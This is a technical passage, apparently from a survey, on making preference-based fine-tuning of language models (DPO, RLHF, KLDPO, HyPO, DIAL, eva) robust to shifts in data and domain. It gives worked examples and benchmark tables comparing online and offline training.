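If training finds the exact robust optimum, the resulting policy's worst-case loss is an upper limit on its expected loss under every distribution in the set. This guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the set, and it applies only to the preference loss. That loss measures how well the policy predicts which of two responses people prefer, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the policy writes good answers to new prompts.

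WDPO and KLDPO, unlike TPO, include the responses in their uncertainty sets. Their optimum still depends on the behaviour policy $\mu$, because each set is centred on the training data and shifts when the data change.

The earlier three-response example, in which raters prefer $y_2$ to both alternatives, shows this. The table gives the optimal KLDPO policies at $\lambda=1$, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. Probabilities are in the order $y_0$, $y_1$, $y_2$.

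| Method | Uniform $\mu$ | Skewed $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | (0.40, 0.07, 0.53) | (0.63, 0.06, 0.31) |
| KLDPO | (0.41, 0.16, 0.43) | (0.54, 0.14, 0.32) |

KLDPO changes less than DPO, but it still switches from $y_2$ to $y_0$ when the comparisons come from the skewed behaviour policy. Enlarging the ambiguity set doesn't fix this. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the worst case for each pair becomes whichever label contradicts the policy, and the optimum approaches the reference policy, which doesn't depend on $\mu$ but also uses no information from the comparisons.

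## Changing the data instead of the objective

SRPO, Nash learning and worst-case training all change the objective. A developer can instead keep DPO or RLHF and make the training data more like the data the policy will handle in use. Pseudo-labelling did this for news summaries by using a stronger model to write the winning responses. Other methods collect fresh responses from the policy as it trains, adapt the reward model to a new domain, or generate new prompts.

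### Coverage

The theoretical case for fresh responses rests on coverage, which measures how likely the source of the data is to produce the responses that a trained policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with online RLHF when preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the reference policy generates the compared responses. They assume that both methods learn a reward with a small average squared error $\varepsilon$ on those responses. The trained policy then falls short of the best possible score on the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

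$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{\pi,x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

For DPO, the maximum runs over every possible policy, so $C$ is one divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. For online RLHF, the maximum runs only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy writes A and B about half the time each and C once in a million responses, no pair contains C, and $\beta=1$. The DPO loss doesn't limit C's probability, so even a policy that writes C 90% of the time can minimise it. RLHF penalises divergence from the reference policy on the responses the trained policy samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, the RLHF optimum can make C at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as under the reference policy.

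This advantage depends on the scores being limited. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score. They argue that developers usually clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. Limiting the KL divergence alone is a weaker safeguard. The theorem allows a divergence of 2, and a policy within that limit could still write C about 18% of the time. The theorem's constant is therefore less than six times better for RLHF than for DPO in this example.

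### Raising a response that no pair contains

DPO training can also raise the probability of a response that is missing from the preference data. Suppose the reference policy writes A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. Raters compare only A and B, and prefer A 90% of the time. If each response has its own adjustable weight and $\beta=1$, gradient descent multiplies A's weight by 3 and divides B's by 3. The weights become 0.30, 0.27 and 0.10, which rescale to probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%.

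C's probability is now 1.5 times what it was, regardless of its quality as an answer. B was so common that its weight fell by more than A's rose, and part of the difference went to C. From a uniform reference policy, the same training would lower C from 33% to 23%.

Song and colleagues saw the probability of unseen responses rise in a simulation with 500 responses, only half of which appeared in comparisons. In another simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, so the policy could generalise from one response to another. DPO and online RL both learned to favour the best response, which appeared in no comparison, while the average probability of the winning responses fell. Raising the probability of an unseen response is therefore harmful only if the model generalises badly.

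Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples, which need no labels. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the difference between offline and online training.

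### Online and offline training on the same prompts

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments used the same 1,000 chat prompts and reward model, and varied how often Llama wrote new responses. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
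|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| DPO, new responses every 5 steps | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| DPO, new responses every step | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Group-relative policy optimisation | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 points on one test and 12 on the other. The offline pairs also came from the model itself, before training, so the gap comes from outdated data rather than from using another model's responses, though part of it may be due to overfitting. The runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, enough for an offline run to repeat each pair more than 40 times, although the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts.

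Generating new responses at every training step seems unnecessary. On competition mathematics, where a program checked the answers, offline DPO scored 53.7%, DPO with new responses every 100 steps scored 58.9%, and fully online DPO scored 58.7%. Less frequent updates let the developer generate many responses in parallel.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why fresh data should help even without deliberate exploration. The first batch moves the policy closer to the optimum. Its responses then cover the optimum's responses better, so the next batch is more informative. For a simplified class of policies and Bradley–Terry preferences, they prove that online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an error of $\epsilon$, where $C$ is now a milder measure of coverage. In the worst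 case, a method restricted to the starting model's responses needs a number proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 4.6 and 10,000.

This result concerns how quickly training approaches an optimum that both methods share, not the dependence on $\mu$ that remains with unlimited data. The measured difference was also much smaller than the worst case. After three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.0% to 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%, about two-thirds of that gain, without any fresh responses.

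Developers who refresh the data sometimes also replace the reference policy with the latest policy, which changes the optimum. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. RLHF's optimal policy then chooses A 90% of the time. Using that policy as the next reference raises the figure to 98.8%, and a third round raises it to 99.9%, without any new information about A. Kim and colleagues show that the REBEL method has this flaw. Its AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version was still improving slightly in its last round, when it scored 44.1%.

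### When a model's own responses are worse data

Fresh responses don't help every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. One set of preference pairs used the dataset's responses, which came from many other models, and another used responses from the model being trained. The same small preference model judged both sets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

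| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| The model itself | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models, then other models again | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models, then the model itself | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

This is close to a direct test of dependence on the behaviour policy $\mu$, because the prompts and judge stay the same while the compared responses change. After one round of DPO, Llama scores 6 points higher with its own responses and Zephyr scores 7 points lower. The result shows that $\mu$ matters in real training runs, but not which of the possible causes is responsible.

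Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn the judge's preferences and later benefits more from its own high-quality responses. This is consistent with Zephyr's gain of 12.5 points from its own responses after it had trained on those of others. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of these methods, similarly describes online preference optimisation as reshaping existing behaviour more than adding new behaviour, because the model can learn only from what it produces. If a weak model writes two bad answers, choosing the better one may not teach it much.

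Generating fresh responses during training also leaves the prompts unchanged. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online on chat prompts alone, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score to 34.9%, compared with 50.4% from chat training. Only the run that mixed both kinds of prompt did well on both, reaching 57.3% on mathematics and 57.1% on Arena-Hard.

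### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model can face unfamiliar inputs even if the prompts never change, because the policy's responses drift during RLHF. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without new labels or samples. They retrain the reward model several times during RLHF, and weight each old comparison by

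$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. This is Shimodaira's correction for covariate shift, applied to responses instead of prompts. If no reward fits all the preferences, the corrected reward ranks responses by their win rate against the current policy instead of $\mu$, much as online IPO does.

The weights can become extreme for long texts. If the current policy makes each token of two 50-token responses 10% more likely, their comparison gets a weight of about 14,000. The error bound in the paper grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the weights may need flattening, which adds some bias. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method produces better final policies than standard RLHF and DPO on summarisation and chat.

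### DIAL: matching source and target

Reweighting can't help with a domain that has no comparisons at all. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), a method called DIAL uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. One language model converts both into embeddings, and two smaller components read them:

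1. The reward head learns the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons.
2. The critic gives each example a score and learns to make the average source and target scores as different as possible. A penalty limits how steeply its scores can change, so the difference approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings.

The language model learns to meet the reward head's objective while reducing the distance the critic measures. If it succeeds, English and Korean answers of similar quality end up close together, and the reward head can score both. Wu and Choudhury tested this with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The last column shows results for a model with access to target labels.

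| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal posts to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as target labels when only the language changed. It recovered little of the difference on essays, where the task changed. Adding a supervised imitation loss on source data did equally well on essays, as measured by rank correlation. The safety result is less relevant than it looks, because both sets of examples came from the same distribution.

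The theory bounds the target error by the source error plus $K/2$ times the Wasserstein distance between domains, where $K$ limits how steeply the reward can change. But making the embeddings overlap doesn't guarantee that good target answers overlap with good source answers. If the model places good target answers on top of bad source answers, the critic measures no distance between the domains, even though the reward is backwards on the target. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut and suggest more varied target data.

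DIAL also adapted the reward model during PPO. After each pass over the prompts, the policy wrote new responses, which DIAL used as unlabelled target data. The test used 227 prompts about when to refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

This is promising, but the test is small and has an unusually clear right answer. Matching whole distributions could become a problem as the policy improves, because the source data contain equal numbers of winners and losers. If 90% of the policy's new responses are good, a perfect match would still place half of the new responses among the old losers, so at least 40% of the new responses would be good but matched to losers.

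### Generating prompts for the worst case

A developer may not know the target domain well enough to collect examples from it. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with eva, a form of asymmetric self-play in which a creator writes prompts and a solver trains on them with DPO or another standard method.

The theory behind eva bases the creator's reward on regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the solver's. Rewarding the creator for prompts on which the solver scores badly would encourage impossible prompts.

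| Prompt | Solver's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard but answerable | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The creator searches for prompts on which the solver has high regret, and the solver is updated to minimise that regret. At the solution of this minimax game, the solver has the smallest possible worst-case regret over the prompts the creator can write. The game resembles worst-case training over prompts, but regret, unlike the loss in group-robust training, excludes the part of a bad score that no policy could remove.

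Nobody knows the best possible reward, so eva estimates regret from the solver's own responses. In each round of the offline version, it does the following:

1. The solver answers each prompt several times, and a reward model scores the answers.
2. The creator samples prompts in proportion to the gap between their best and worst scores.
3. A language model rewrites the selected prompts to make them harder or more varied.
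4. The solver trains on its best and worst answers to the new prompts.

The estimate can miss the prompts that matter most. If the solver answers a prompt equally badly every time, the gap is zero, however large the true regret. The creator also follows a fixed procedure instead of learning to win, so the guarantee for the exact game doesn't apply.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored 41.3% on Arena-Hard before DPO. The table shows the effect of different prompts in a second round of DPO.

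| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Original prompts with high estimated regret | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Rewrites of randomly chosen prompts | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| Rewrites of prompts with low estimated regret | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Rewrites of prompts with high estimated regret (eva) | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| New prompts, mostly from people | 59.8% | 55.7% |

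Rewriting random prompts gives 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard. Selecting prompts by regret adds the other 2.6, little more than the sampling error of one score. Still, favouring prompts with low estimated regret removes nearly all the gain, so the estimate seems to measure something useful. With an online reinforcement learning method, eva raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.6% to 62.4%.

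The generated prompts were at least as useful as new human ones, which could save developers much of the work of collecting prompts. They don't clearly make the model robust to unfamiliar domains. Over successive rounds, the prompts became harder and shifted towards mathematics and coding. That shift may suit Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, while scores on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed. Ye and colleagues didn't test the model on a domain that the generated prompts had missed.

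### Judges, labels and target data

SRPO and the worst-case versions of DPO can train on an existing set of comparisons, but online training needs a judgement for every new pair, and few developers can ask people for these throughout training. As a less demanding compromise, Pan and colleagues describe generating one batch of the model's responses before training and mixing them with existing data. Most online methods instead get their judgements from a reward model or another language model, so the policy also learns that judge's mistakes. In the chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a score that corrected for length.

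DIAL needs examples from the target domain, including responses, but no new labels or outside judge. A developer could easily collect such examples when moving from Reddit posts to news articles, but not when preparing for whatever users will ask next year. DIAL also assumes that people want the same things in both domains.

With eva, the developer doesn't have to describe the target domain, but the reward model has to judge prompts increasingly unlike its training data. Ye and colleagues assume that the reward model is always correct, though they acknowledge that it would need further training as the prompts change. They also found larger gains with better reward models. A wide gap between the best and worst scores for responses to a prompt may reflect the reward model's error rather than high regret, and eva would then generate more prompts of the kind that the reward model misjudges.
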